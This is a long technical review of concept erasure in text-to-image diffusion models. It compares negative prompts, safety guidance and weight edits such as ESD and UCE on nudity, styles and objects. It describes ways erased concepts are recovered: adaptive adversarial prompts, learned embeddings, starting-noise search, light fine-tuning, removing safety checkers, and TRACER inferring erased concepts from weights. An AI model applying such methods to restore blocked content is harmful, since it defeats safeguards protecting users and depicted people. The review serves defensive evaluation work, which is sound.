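Weight edits trained to resist attacks can also look stronger than they are when tested on fixed prompts. On the fixed set, Jain and colleagues found success rates of 15 percent against ESD and 0 percent against AdvUnlearn. When Li and colleagues later ran UnlearnDiffAtk separately against each edited model, the rates were 76 and 65 percent. The two teams probably used different versions of AdvUnlearn, because 15 percent of the prompts in the newer study brought the concept back even before the attack changed them. The attack still raised that rate to 65 percent.

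The fixed UnlearnDiffAtk set may not be adversarial. The percentages that Li and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 142 prompts. Jain and colleagues used a set of the same size and describe its prompts as benign before the attack. If the two sets are the same, the fixed test contains the prompts the attack starts from rather than the ones it produces. This would also explain why the negative prompt beats ESD on this set, as it does on I2P.

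Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. *SafeGuider* (2025), an inference-time defence, limited attackers who knew exactly how it worked to a success rate of at most 1.84 percent in its developers' own tests. The paper's explanation is that changes that help a prompt evade the defence also make it less likely to produce a harmful image. Developers have a reason to stop once their own attacks fail, so an outside team's result would be more convincing.

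There seems to be no comparable test of a plain negative prompt from 2025 or 2026, and Jain and colleagues tested their repaired version only on fixed prompts. That version steers the image mainly when the model's prediction for the user's prompt is close to its prediction for the negative prompt. A prompt that produced nudity while keeping the two predictions apart would largely avoid the steering, but there is no particular reason to expect such prompts in sets made before the method existed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

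### Adding a second defence

An operator can combine defences. Hsu and colleagues added Stable Diffusion's safety checker to each defence and repeated their attack. For nudity, the attack's success rate fell from 35 to 8 percent with a negative prompt and from 36 to 9 percent with ESD. For violence, which the checker doesn't cover, the rates fell only from 80 to 68 percent and from 54 to 49 percent, respectively. The attack wasn't designed to evade the checker, so one that was might succeed more often.

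Adding safety guidance to an edited model is less reliable. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) added SLD Medium or SAFREE to DUO, which edits a model using pairs of unsafe and safe images. They tested four strengths of the edit on 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts. With the weakest edit, SLD lowered the attack success rate from 56 to 52 percent, and SAFREE lowered it to 43 percent. With a stronger edit, SAFREE raised the rate from 7 to 16 percent.

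Shin and colleagues argue that an edited model no longer responds to words such as "nudity", so guiding it away from its prediction for those words has little effect. In support of this explanation, when they replaced the words with an embedding learned from unsafe images, SLD lowered the rate for the weakest edit from 56 to 6 percent, although the images changed more. But SLD Medium does almost nothing against Ring-A-Bell even on an unedited model, so its small benefit on edited models doesn't show that the two kinds of defence are incompatible.

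The claim in the paper's title is also too strong for violence. On 150 ordinary I2P prompts, the weakest edit left 81 percent of images unsafe, and adding either SLD or SAFREE roughly halved that share.

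## What happens when users hold the model weights

The main argument for weight editing is that guidance and filters offer no protection once users run the model themselves, while an edited model no longer contains the concept. Researchers largely accept the first claim but disagree about the second, and most of the evidence since 2023 suggests that edited models usually still contain the concept.

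### Guidance and filters on a user's own computer

A user who has the model weights can delete a negative prompt, turn off SLD or remove the safety checker, which leaves the unmodified model. Pham and colleagues give this as the reason researchers moved on to editing weights, as do Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*

These controls still have some use in a downloaded model. A sensible default can protect users from generating nude images by accident, since users who don't want such images have no reason to switch it off. It doesn't stop users who do want them, because they can disable it.

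### Recovering a concept without retraining

In 2023, Pham and colleagues tested whether seven removal methods had removed the concepts they targeted. They kept the weights fixed because they considered retraining a trivial way to bring a concept back. Instead, they learned a new input embedding for each concept from example pictures. Someone who holds the weights can supply an embedding that matches no text anyone could type.

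The table compares the results for the learned embeddings with the earlier results for prompts that name the ten Imagenette objects and the two actors. It shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object or actor.

| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned embedding | Actors, by name | Actors, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
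| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| SLD Medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

(Forget-Me-Not trains the model to pay less attention to the concept's name. The other weight edits are the methods of Gandikota, Kumari, and Heng and Soh described earlier.)

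The learned embeddings also recovered erased styles and nudity. Fifty people rated how closely images matched an artist's style, and the average rose from 1.3 out of 5 for the protected models to 3.7 with the learned embeddings, higher than the average for the unmodified model's imitations. On I2P, the average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171. The unmodified model's count was 100, presumably because most I2P prompts don't contain a request for nudity, while the learned embedding adds one to every prompt.

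The attack sometimes failed to recover the erased concept. With Forget-Me-Not, the classifier recognised almost no churches, chain saws or English springer spaniels even after the attack. Pham and colleagues note that models that resist the attack can produce poor images for unrelated prompts, so some of this resistance may come from general damage to the model.

The ordinary version of the attack didn't work against a negative prompt or SLD. Pham and colleagues had to adapt it so that the search took the guidance into account. If they had used the same attack on every method, the two guidance methods would have looked safer than weight editing, which is the opposite of what the table shows. (The results label the SLD setting Medium, but the appendix lists the values for Max. Medium seems more likely, because they describe Max as the hardest setting to beat.)

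Someone who holds the weights, though, has no need to attack a negative prompt, because they can simply delete it and get the unmodified model's 77.9 percent on objects. The attack on ESD reaches only 60.1 percent and takes example pictures and a fair amount of computing power. Weight editing therefore makes recovery harder, but one person can do the work and pass the embedding on to others.

### Did the embedding find the concept or teach it?

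The attack uses textual inversion, which was designed to teach a model something new from a few pictures. It might therefore have taught the edited models what a golf ball looks like, rather than recovering information that remained after the erasure.

Pham and colleagues checked this by trying the technique on things the model had probably never learned. They searched LAION-5B for four film characters and found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or none of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the dataset's release. Learned embeddings reproduced the first two characters much better than the other two. The team also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one without any zeros, and the technique produced worse zeros with that one.

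These controls are sample images without success rates, so we can't tell how much of the 60 percent came from teaching, but they make it unlikely that most of it did.

Pham and colleagues propose that erasure works like a filter on the input. The edited model no longer draws the concept in response to its name or similar wording, but it can still draw it from other inputs. In support of this, they found that embeddings learned on edited models also produced the concept in unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model could already produce the concept from these embeddings, and the edit had not removed that ability.

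This explanation fits UCE well because UCE changes how the model handles a particular word. It applies less clearly to objects erased with ESD, because Pham and colleagues erased them with ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention. The objects still came back, so the problem isn't limited to edits of the cross-attention layers, where the prompt conditions the image.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

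Lu and colleagues, whose team includes the lead developers of both ESD and the 2023 attack, distinguish between avoidance and destruction. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but can still draw it, while destruction makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

They erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried several ways to bring each one back. The last column shows how often a classifier still recognised other concepts in the edited model's images, so higher is better there. All figures are percentages.

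| Method | Erased concept, by name | Learned embedding | Finishing an image begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

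STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model to make images of the concept less likely.

Every method appears to work when the prompt names the erased concept. Learned embeddings, however, recover the concept in most images from UCE, ESD-x and RECE, and in very few from the bottom three methods. On this evidence, a weight edit can remove a concept much more thoroughly than the 2023 results suggested, but with substantial damage to unrelated concepts. Models edited with STEREO or gradient ascent produced recognisable images of unrelated concepts only about half the time, compared with three quarters for UCE.

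RECE's result also shows how little prompt-based tests can tell us about weight holders. An attack that searched for adversarial text succeeded against RECE only 7 percent of the time, while learned embeddings succeeded 58 percent of the time. (ESD-u's 31.8 percent is about half of what Pham and colleagues found for objects. The two teams tested slightly different concepts, and different trained copies of the model or a different search could also explain the gap.)

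In the test of partly finished images, the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. The test is useful for diagnosis because a model with no knowledge of the concept should have trouble completing the image. It isn't a realistic threat, since anyone who has the original model can use it directly. STEREO did much worse on this test than against learned embeddings, which suggests that it had partly hidden the concept.

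Lu and colleagues also tried inpainting, in which the edited model fills in the missing part of a picture. The task vector model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*. The classifier scores were between 62 and 69 percent for every edited model, but they are of little use because the classifier saw the whole image, including the untouched part of the original.

Adding extra noise during sampling also brought some concepts back. With ESD-x, a classifier recognised the concept in 31 percent of images, although this counts only the best match from several attempts. In a few cases, the added noise recovered a church when neither a learned embedding nor an adversarial prompt could. A concept that one test fails to recover may therefore still be recoverable by another, even in a model that seems to have destroyed it.

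### Changing the starting noise

Someone who holds the model weights also controls the noise from which an image starts. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts each, including nudity, van Gogh's style and churches. Given an existing picture of an erased concept, they could find starting noise from which the edited model closely reproduced that picture.

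They then checked whether this noise was unusual by comparing the noise for pictures of the erased concept with the noise for ordinary COCO photographs. A score of 1 means that both are equally typical of the random noise the model normally starts from, and a high score means that the erased concept has become much less likely. The highest score was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the unmodified one.

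Reproducing a given picture is weaker evidence that a model remembers an erased concept than drawing a new picture of it. A good image model might reconstruct a photograph of something it had never seen, and Rusanovsky and colleagues deliberately count this as memory too. Their results show that edited models can still produce pictures of erased concepts, but are less convincing about whether an edited model could draw a new picture of a church on request.

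In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that would make an edited model generate the erased concept from an ordinary prompt. Across eight erasure methods, this attack restored concepts more effectively than the earlier attacks they compared it with. They also measured how well the images matched the prompt, because an attack can score highly by triggering the detector without producing the concept.

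### Concepts that return after further training

People who download a model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own pictures. This can bring an erased concept back even if nobody intends it to. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the edited models on pictures of other things in the same category. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of different celebrities.

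The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after this training, in percent. The objects were cars, ships and birds, and the unsafe content included violence and self-harm.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
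| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

ESD and EraseDiff, another method that retrains the model, lost almost all of their effect on objects. UCE hardly changed. For unsafe content, this is because UCE had removed so little that not much could return. Its result for celebrities is more impressive, but may partly reflect damage to the model. In the SPEED paper's tests, using UCE to erase 100 celebrities also made most other celebrities unrecognisable. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues say they chose settings that kept the edited models useful.

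Very little training can bring back erased concepts. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps were enough to start bringing them back. With some methods, erased objects also appeared unprompted, such as a car in response to a prompt for an airplane.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain this as an overlap between the weight changes made by the new training and those made by the erasure. Suppose the new training moves the weights in a direction with a component of 0.6 along the direction that represents the erased concept and 0.8 at right angles to it. Each unit of movement then shifts the weights by 0.6 along the concept's direction, even though the training pictures never show the concept.

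They prove a lower bound on this effect for a simplified linear model and conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. The bound doesn't quite support this, and the experiments are better evidence. The bound depends on whichever training direction overlaps least with the concept, so it falls to zero if even one direction has no overlap with it.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found more mixed results. They fine-tuned edited models in ten stages, moving from images closely related to the erased concept to less related ones. They counted the concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30 percent of images and the CLIP score was close to the original model's.

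- With ESD-u, golf balls returned after only 50 training images, and van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage.
- With ESD-x, golf balls returned at the fourth stage, and van Gogh's style didn't return.
- With Receler, neither returned.
- With UCE, van Gogh's style didn't return, but the golf ball test was meaningless because the classifier still recognised 80 percent of golf balls after erasure.

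They suggest that ESD-u is easier to undo because it changes the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates. They also think that a style is spread across more of the network than an object, so more of the network has to change before the style returns. They tested only one style and one object, which is too few to show whether this is a general rule.

Erasure is harder to maintain when users retrain the model to restore the erased concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used light fine-tuning to restore objects erased with ESD and UCE, even though UCE's edits had survived training on other images in the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues.

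Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased concepts were dormant all along. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because one of their two approaches was DreamBooth, a tool normally used to teach a model new subjects, such as a user's own dog or face. DreamBooth could teach a model to draw a church even if the model had never been trained on images of churches. Liu and Zhang recognise the wider problem and call it a paradox, since better methods for personalising image models also make erased concepts easier to restore.

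### Defences against relearning

Some developers now try to make erasure survive further training. Aladawi and colleagues train an already edited model for about six more minutes, allowing only weight changes that shouldn't affect a chosen set of concepts that look like the erased one. When the erased concept is a golf ball, the set includes pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, which worked better than other sports balls.

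Aladawi and colleagues' claim that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure" is stronger than their results support. With ESD-u, the extra training delayed the return of golf balls from the first stage to the fourth, but with ESD-x it made no difference. The best result was for van Gogh's style erased with ESD-u, where the highest recognition rate during retraining fell from 71.4 to 28.6 percent. They call this complete protection, though 28.6 percent is only just below their 30 percent threshold.

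The guarantee also has a problem in principle, because the restriction applies to the developer's extra training, and users who train the model later don't have to follow it.

Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence, simulates retraining while it erases the concept. It prepares the model so that an attempt to relearn the concept also ruins related, harmless ones. Aladawi and colleagues object that this would also harm legitimate fine-tuning, and that preparing the model takes about two hours and more memory than most people's computers have.

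Meta-Unlearning may damage the model before anyone retrains it. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside other erasure methods and found that after it erased an object, related objects were recognisable in only 36 percent of images, compared with 87 percent for UCE. A developer who uses Meta-Unlearning therefore gives every user a worse model to make the concept harder to restore for the few who would try.

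### Edited weights can reveal the erased concepts

Publishing an edited model can reveal which concepts the developer erased, a risk that a hosted model with a hidden negative prompt doesn't have. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, showed that someone with both the original and the edited weights can identify the erased concepts. Their program, TRACER, compares the two sets of weights and searches a list of candidate words for those that best account for the changes. It takes seconds and generates no images.

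On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified all the erased objects and no others for every edited model in most of the tests, including models with 20 objects erased by UCE. Its lowest score by this measure was 94 percent, for five objects erased with ESD and for ten erased with a method called ConceptPrune.

When ESD had erased five objects, TRACER found all of them, but comparing images from the two models found only 16 percent on average, even when given the number of erased objects. The comparison probably missed so many because erasure also changes images of concepts that the developer didn't mean to erase.

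This matters most for people who ask a developer to remove their likeness. An attacker who found a private individual's name among the erased concepts would learn whom the developer was trying to protect. Deng and colleagues give this as a motivation, but they tested objects, styles and explicit content, not private individuals. TRACER can also only find names that are on the attacker's list of candidates.

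TRACER needs the original weights, so it doesn't work on a new model if the developer edits it before its first release and never publishes the unedited version.

### Comparison with filtered training data

The alternative is to train a model on data without the concept, which George and colleagues call the gold standard for erasure. They scored edited models on how closely they matched such a model, with zero for a perfect match. On artists' styles, UCE scored 138, ESD-x 200 and MACE 67,370. But UCE had removed the style from only 29 percent of images, so a low score here mostly means the edit did little damage.

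On ordinary prompts, training on filtered data has reduced flagged images less than weight editing has. In the I2P test by Gandikota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 flagged images, and version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417, or 48 percent fewer. Editing version 1.4 with ESD reduced the number by 83 percent.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 had evidently still learned to draw nudity, so its results don't show how a model that had learned nothing about nudity would behave. One likely reason is that the filters used on its training images were imperfect. Pham and colleagues cite research that found many offensive pictures in LAION-400M, an earlier collection of web images, even though standard filters had been applied.

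Tests with film characters and handwritten digits suggest that such a model should be harder to attack with learned embeddings. Someone who has the weights and example pictures could still retrain it to produce the concept, because fine-tuning can teach a model things it has never seen. No preparation of the weights can prevent this, so the fair test of a weight edit is whether restoring the concept takes as much work as teaching it from scratch. ESD-u clearly fails this test for golf balls, which the model could generate again after training on 50 pictures of other things.

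## Fast and newer models in which negative prompts may not work

Almost all the comparisons so far use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX differ from it in ways that affect both weight edits and negative prompts. Some of them make only one prediction per step, so a negative prompt does nothing unless the operator runs a second prediction, which takes more compute.

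### What has changed since 2022

Many newer models learn by flow matching. Training mixes an image with noise along a straight line, and the network learns to predict the velocity, which is the noise minus the image. Suppose one number in the latent is 2 and its noise is 1, so the velocity is −1. At a noise level of 0.6, the mixture is 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.4, and a correct prediction recovers the original value, 1.4 − 0.6 × (−1) = 2. Classifier-free guidance works on velocities just as it does on noise predictions, so flow matching alone doesn't disable negative prompts.

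These models also replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes the text and the image as one sequence. They have no separate cross-attention layers for UCE to edit, so it has to change the layers that first bring the prompt's embedding into the transformer.

*Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) explains that guidance has changed too. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still makes two predictions per step and combines them, but FLUX.1-dev makes only one because its developers trained it to imitate a guided model and take the guidance scale as an input.

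Few-step distillation trains a fast model, the student, to produce in one to four steps what a slower model, the teacher, produces in 28 or 50. Examples of student models are Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, FLUX Schnell and SDXL-Turbo. Developers often train guidance of a fixed strength into the student's weights. According to *IB-Flow* (2026), they do this because ordinary guidance doubles the computation per step and because imitating the teacher's guidance is mainly what makes few-step generation possible.

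### Why the negative prompt drops out of the formula

At a guidance scale of 1, the negative prediction cancels out of the negative-prompt formula. If the prompt prediction is 1 and the negative prediction is 0.8, the result is 0.8 + 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 1, and any other negative prediction also gives 1. A model with built-in guidance normally runs at this scale, so the software doesn't compute the negative prediction.

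An operator can restore the negative prompt by computing the second prediction and raising the scale. In *Normalized Attention Guidance*, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) found that this increased the time per step on FLUX from 487 to 975 milliseconds. A negative prompt adds no time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it adds about two seconds per image on a four-step FLUX model. A weight edit that takes five minutes to train would therefore save time overall after roughly 150 images.

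Negative prompts may also make the images from few-step models unusable. With many small steps, the predictions for two prompts stay similar enough for their difference to be a useful direction. Chen and colleagues explain that with one to four large steps, the two predictions describe quite different pictures, and extrapolating from one past the other severely distorts the image. For example, if the predictions for the positive and negative prompts are 1 and 0.9, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 1.65. If they are 1 and −0.5, it gives 10.75, and few steps remain to correct the error. This is the opposite of guidance collapse, in which the two predictions are too close together.

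### Nudity on FLUX.1-dev

FLUX.1-dev takes many steps, so it has the first problem but not the second. Jain and colleagues applied their repaired negative prompt (anchoring with steering) to it and compared the results with weight edits on I2P. One of these edits, EraseAnything (2025), was designed for flow-matching transformers. It trains a LoRA with an ESD-style target and also reduces the model's attention to the concept's name.

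| Method | Flagged on I2P | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 605 | 20.41 | 30.87 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 521 | 22.69 | 29.91 |
| ESD | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| Anchored negative prompt with steering | 10 | 21.41 | 30.91 |

(The totals add up three groups of body parts, so one image may count more than once.)

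The repaired negative prompt removed far more than any weight edit and worsened FID and CLIP score the least. Among the weight edits, UCE removed the most but greatly reduced quality. The comparison didn't include a plain negative prompt, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the repair and how much from adding a negative prediction at all.

The repaired version also reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts, from 83 to 9 percent on the 16-token Ring-A-Bell set and from 49 to 3 percent on P4D. This test did not compare it with other methods.

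Jain and colleagues report that the time per image rose 61 percent, from 29.6 to 47.6 seconds. This is a surprisingly small increase for a method that needs three predictions and a gradient, since adding just a second prediction doubled the time per step in the other study. Perhaps their baseline already made two predictions, or the full method didn't run at every step.

### Erasure in few-step models

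In October 2026, Ziv and Sharif published a study of whether concept erasure still works in fast models. They generated five images for each of 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and used NudeNet to detect nudity. Because the teacher model for FLUX Schnell is secret, they also distilled FLUX.1-dev into their own four-step model, FLUX SCFM, using a lighter form of distillation. The table gives the percentage of images flagged.

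| Method | SD 3.5 Large, 28 steps | SD 3.5 Turbo, 4 steps | FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | FLUX SCFM, 4 steps | FLUX Schnell, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 | 18.2 |
| SPEED | 22.4 | 28.9 | 22.8 | 30.8 | 21.0 |
| DICE | – | 3.2 | – | 5.3 | 4.6 |

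Even without erasure, both students produced more nudity than their teachers. New unsafe training data can't easily explain this for FLUX SCFM, because the team had filtered its training images. Running a slow model with fewer steps had a similar but smaller effect. When FLUX.1-dev used 16 steps instead of 50, the share of flagged images rose from 25.6 to 28.1 percent, and with EraseAnything it rose from 8.2 to 10.0 percent.

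Ziv and Sharif conclude that existing erasure methods are markedly less effective on few-step models. More nudity did remain in each student than in its teacher, but the students also started with more. Measured as a share of the original nudity, the picture is mixed:

- EraseAnything lost the most. It removed 39 percent on SD 3.5 Large and 7 percent on Turbo.
- ESD fell from 66 to 53 percent on the same pair. On FLUX it hardly changed with the lighter distillation (78 percent on FLUX.1-dev and 74 percent on FLUX SCFM), but it removed only 24 percent on Schnell.
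- UCE removed between 15 and 30 percent everywhere, and did slightly better on Turbo than on its teacher.
- SPEED removed about a tenth or less on every model.

So distillation mainly weakened the methods that retrain the model. The two that calculate new weights from a formula were weak to begin with.

The results for FLUX.1-dev also contradict the I2P comparison, in which UCE removed 71 percent of the nudity and ESD 16 percent. Here, UCE removed 18 percent and ESD 78 percent. The prompts are probably not the main reason, because ESD also beat UCE on I2P when Ziv and Sharif tested FLUX SCFM. The difference in settings is a more likely reason. Ziv and Sharif searched for the strength and learning rate that erased the most while preserving quality. Their UCE edit left image quality unchanged, whereas the UCE edit in the other study badly damaged it. Neither ranking can be assumed to hold in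 general.

A developer who has both the slow teacher model and the fast student model can also train EraseAnything's LoRA on the teacher and load it into the student. This worked better than editing the student directly, but the resulting model was still less safe than the edited teacher.

### Why fast models are harder to edit

Ziv and Sharif first checked whether training for speed and training for erasure change the weights in opposite directions. On SD 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, the two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles, so the two aims don't directly conflict.

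Another proposed cause is that strongly distilled models react more to small changes. A small random change to the weights altered the predictions more than twice as much in SD 3.5 Turbo as in its teacher, and more than four times as much in FLUX Schnell as in FLUX.1-dev. An edit to a distilled model is therefore more likely to have unintended effects.

The second cause is built-in guidance. ESD's target depends on the difference between the concept prediction and the unconditional prediction. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0 in the teacher. If the student has guidance of 3.5 built in and the same unconditional prediction, its concept prediction is 2.8, so ESD trains it towards −2.8 instead of −0.8. The difference also changes direction. The cosine similarity between the student's difference and the slower model's was only 0.30 for Turbo and 0.07 for Schnell.

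One result fits this second explanation poorly. If extra guidance spoils the target, turning it off during the edit should help. FLUX.1-dev and FLUX SCFM allow this, but doing so made EraseAnything worse. The share of flagged images rose from 8 to 14 percent on FLUX.1-dev and from 16 to 26 percent on FLUX SCFM.

DICE, the new method in the table, keeps ESD's target but changes the images it trains on. ESD normally trains on partly denoised images from the model's own run. In a fast model these are mostly noise, and the edit is least reliable on such images. DICE instead has the student generate a finished image, then mixes in a random amount of noise, so training covers all noise levels evenly. It also uses EraseAnything's attention penalty and a second penalty for drifting from the unedited student. Training takes about five minutes.

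DICE removed far more nudity than the older methods, but the figures should be read with caution. With DICE on SD 3.5 Turbo, NudeNet flagged 3 percent of the images, but Stable Diffusion's safety checker still flagged 43 percent, down from 66 percent. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded against DICE 27 percent of the time on Turbo, 46 percent on Schnell and 50 percent on FLUX SCFM.

### Results on SDXL-Turbo

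Xiahou and colleagues tested erasure on SDXL-Turbo in the same month. They erased nudity, van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, and measured the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer found the concept. The table gives the average over the four concepts. ConceptPrune switches off neurons linked to the concept, and SAEUron uses a sparse autoencoder to suppress the concept during sampling.

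| Method | SD 1.4, 50 steps | SDXL, 30 steps | SDXL-Turbo, 4 steps | SDXL-Turbo, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | – | 6 | 18 |
| ESD | 73 | 42 | 28 | 17 |
| UCE | 66 | 45 | 32 | 41 |
| ConceptPrune | 51 | 78 | 45 | 39 |
| SAEUron | 97 | 42 | 23 | 44 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 95 | 89 | 69 | 80 |

With one step, ESD's images were almost identical to the unmodified model's. Its four-step average comes mostly from parachutes, where the edit produced abstract, cartoonish pictures. Xiahou and colleagues attribute the failure to ESD's reliance on many denoising steps. But ESD and UCE also lost much of their effect on SDXL, which takes 30 steps, so the small number of steps is only part of the problem. Both methods date from 2023, and settings chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not suit a larger model.

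Adversarial prompts gave a similar ranking. On the MMA-Diffusion set, 42 percent of images from unmodified SDXL-Turbo showed nudity, compared with 38 percent for ESD, 37 percent for UCE, 17 percent for Concept Acupuncturist and 6 percent for ConceptPrune.

Neither October study included a negative prompt in its removal tests, but Xiahou and colleagues timed two other inference-time controls on SDXL-Turbo. SAFREE added 14 percent to the time per image, and the repaired negative prompt added 126 percent. Xiahou and colleagues call the added cost non-negligible, but they estimate it at $110 to $960 per million images, which is less than a tenth of a cent per image.

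### Restoring negative prompts in fast models

Several methods avoid the divergence problem by applying the negative prompt inside the network's attention layers. The simplest, NASA, computes each layer's output for both prompts and subtracts a multiple of the negative prompt's output. Chen and colleagues found that NASA produced broken images on FLUX Schnell even at low strength.

Their own method, Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG), has three stages:

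1. It moves the layer's output away from the negative prompt's output, using the same arithmetic as ordinary guidance.
2. If the result is too large compared with the original output, it shrinks the result to a fixed limit.
3. It blends the result with the original output.

Suppose the output for the user's prompt is (2, 1), where the second number represents an unwanted tiger, and the output for "tiger" is (0, 2). The first output minus the second is (2, −1), so with a strength of 2, the first stage gives (2, 1) + 2 × (2, −1) = (6, −1). The sizes of these numbers add up to 7, compared with 3 originally. If the limit is twice the original size, the second stage shrinks the output to about (5.1, −0.9). Averaging this with the original gives about (3.6, 0.1), so the tiger has nearly vanished and the other content is stronger.

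NAG saves little time on FLUX, where it adds 87 percent to the time per step, compared with 100 percent for a full second prediction. On SD 3.5 Large it adds 43 percent instead of 95. In the published examples, it removes glasses and a tiger from four-step images. However, the measurements all use "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt, so they show that NAG improves image quality but provide little evidence of how reliably it removes a concept.

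*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) tested removal more directly. Its method flips the sign of the negative prompt's contribution to the image. On the paper's benchmark, where a higher score means images obeyed the negative prompt more often, the method scored 0.42 at a setting that favours image quality and 0.55 at a stronger one. Earlier methods for few-step models scored 0.32 to 0.38, and ordinary negative prompts in slower models scored 0.30.

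A successor, *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026), subtracts only the part of the negative output that is at right angles to the output for the user's prompt, to protect the rest of the picture. In the tiger example, that part is (−0.8, 1.6), and subtracting half of it gives (2.4, 0.2).

The proposed method was tested on 200 cases in which a model tends to add something the prompt didn't mention, such as a bathtub in a bathroom. In a human evaluation on FLUX, it beat the next best method by about 19 percent. In the paper's examples, an ordinary negative prompt often blurred the image without removing the object.

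This benchmark does not test the most important case for safety, in which a user asks for the forbidden concept. If the outputs for the positive and negative prompts point in the same direction, the negative output has no component perpendicular to the positive one, so the method changes nothing. NAG also changes nothing if the two outputs are identical. Judging by their formulas, both methods should therefore have a weakness similar to guidance collapse.

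*Signed Rectified Flow* provides some evidence on safety. Its adaptive guidance reduced nudity from adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 while keeping CLIP and aesthetic scores steady. But the method needs separate predictions for the wanted and unwanted content, so using it on a model that normally makes only one prediction would bring back the extra computation of a second.

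## What a fair comparison needs

Two studies ranked UCE and ESD in opposite orders on FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, whether a negative prompt beats ESD depends on the concept, the prompts and the team running the test. Some of these disagreements reflect real differences between concepts and models. Others come from researchers' choices in setting up the test, such as the wording of the negative prompt or a detector's confidence threshold. A fair comparison has to keep those choices from deciding the result.

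### Tuning the baseline

Researchers usually adjust a new method until it works well but often run the baseline on its default settings. For a negative prompt, the most important setting is the wording. In the single-word trials by Chen and colleagues, the obvious word wasn't always the best. On prompts about horror, "horror" removed 56 percent of the unsafe images, while "human flesh" removed all of them. On prompts about fights, "violence" removed 74 percent but "weapons" removed none. The sets were small, so a larger test might narrow the gaps.

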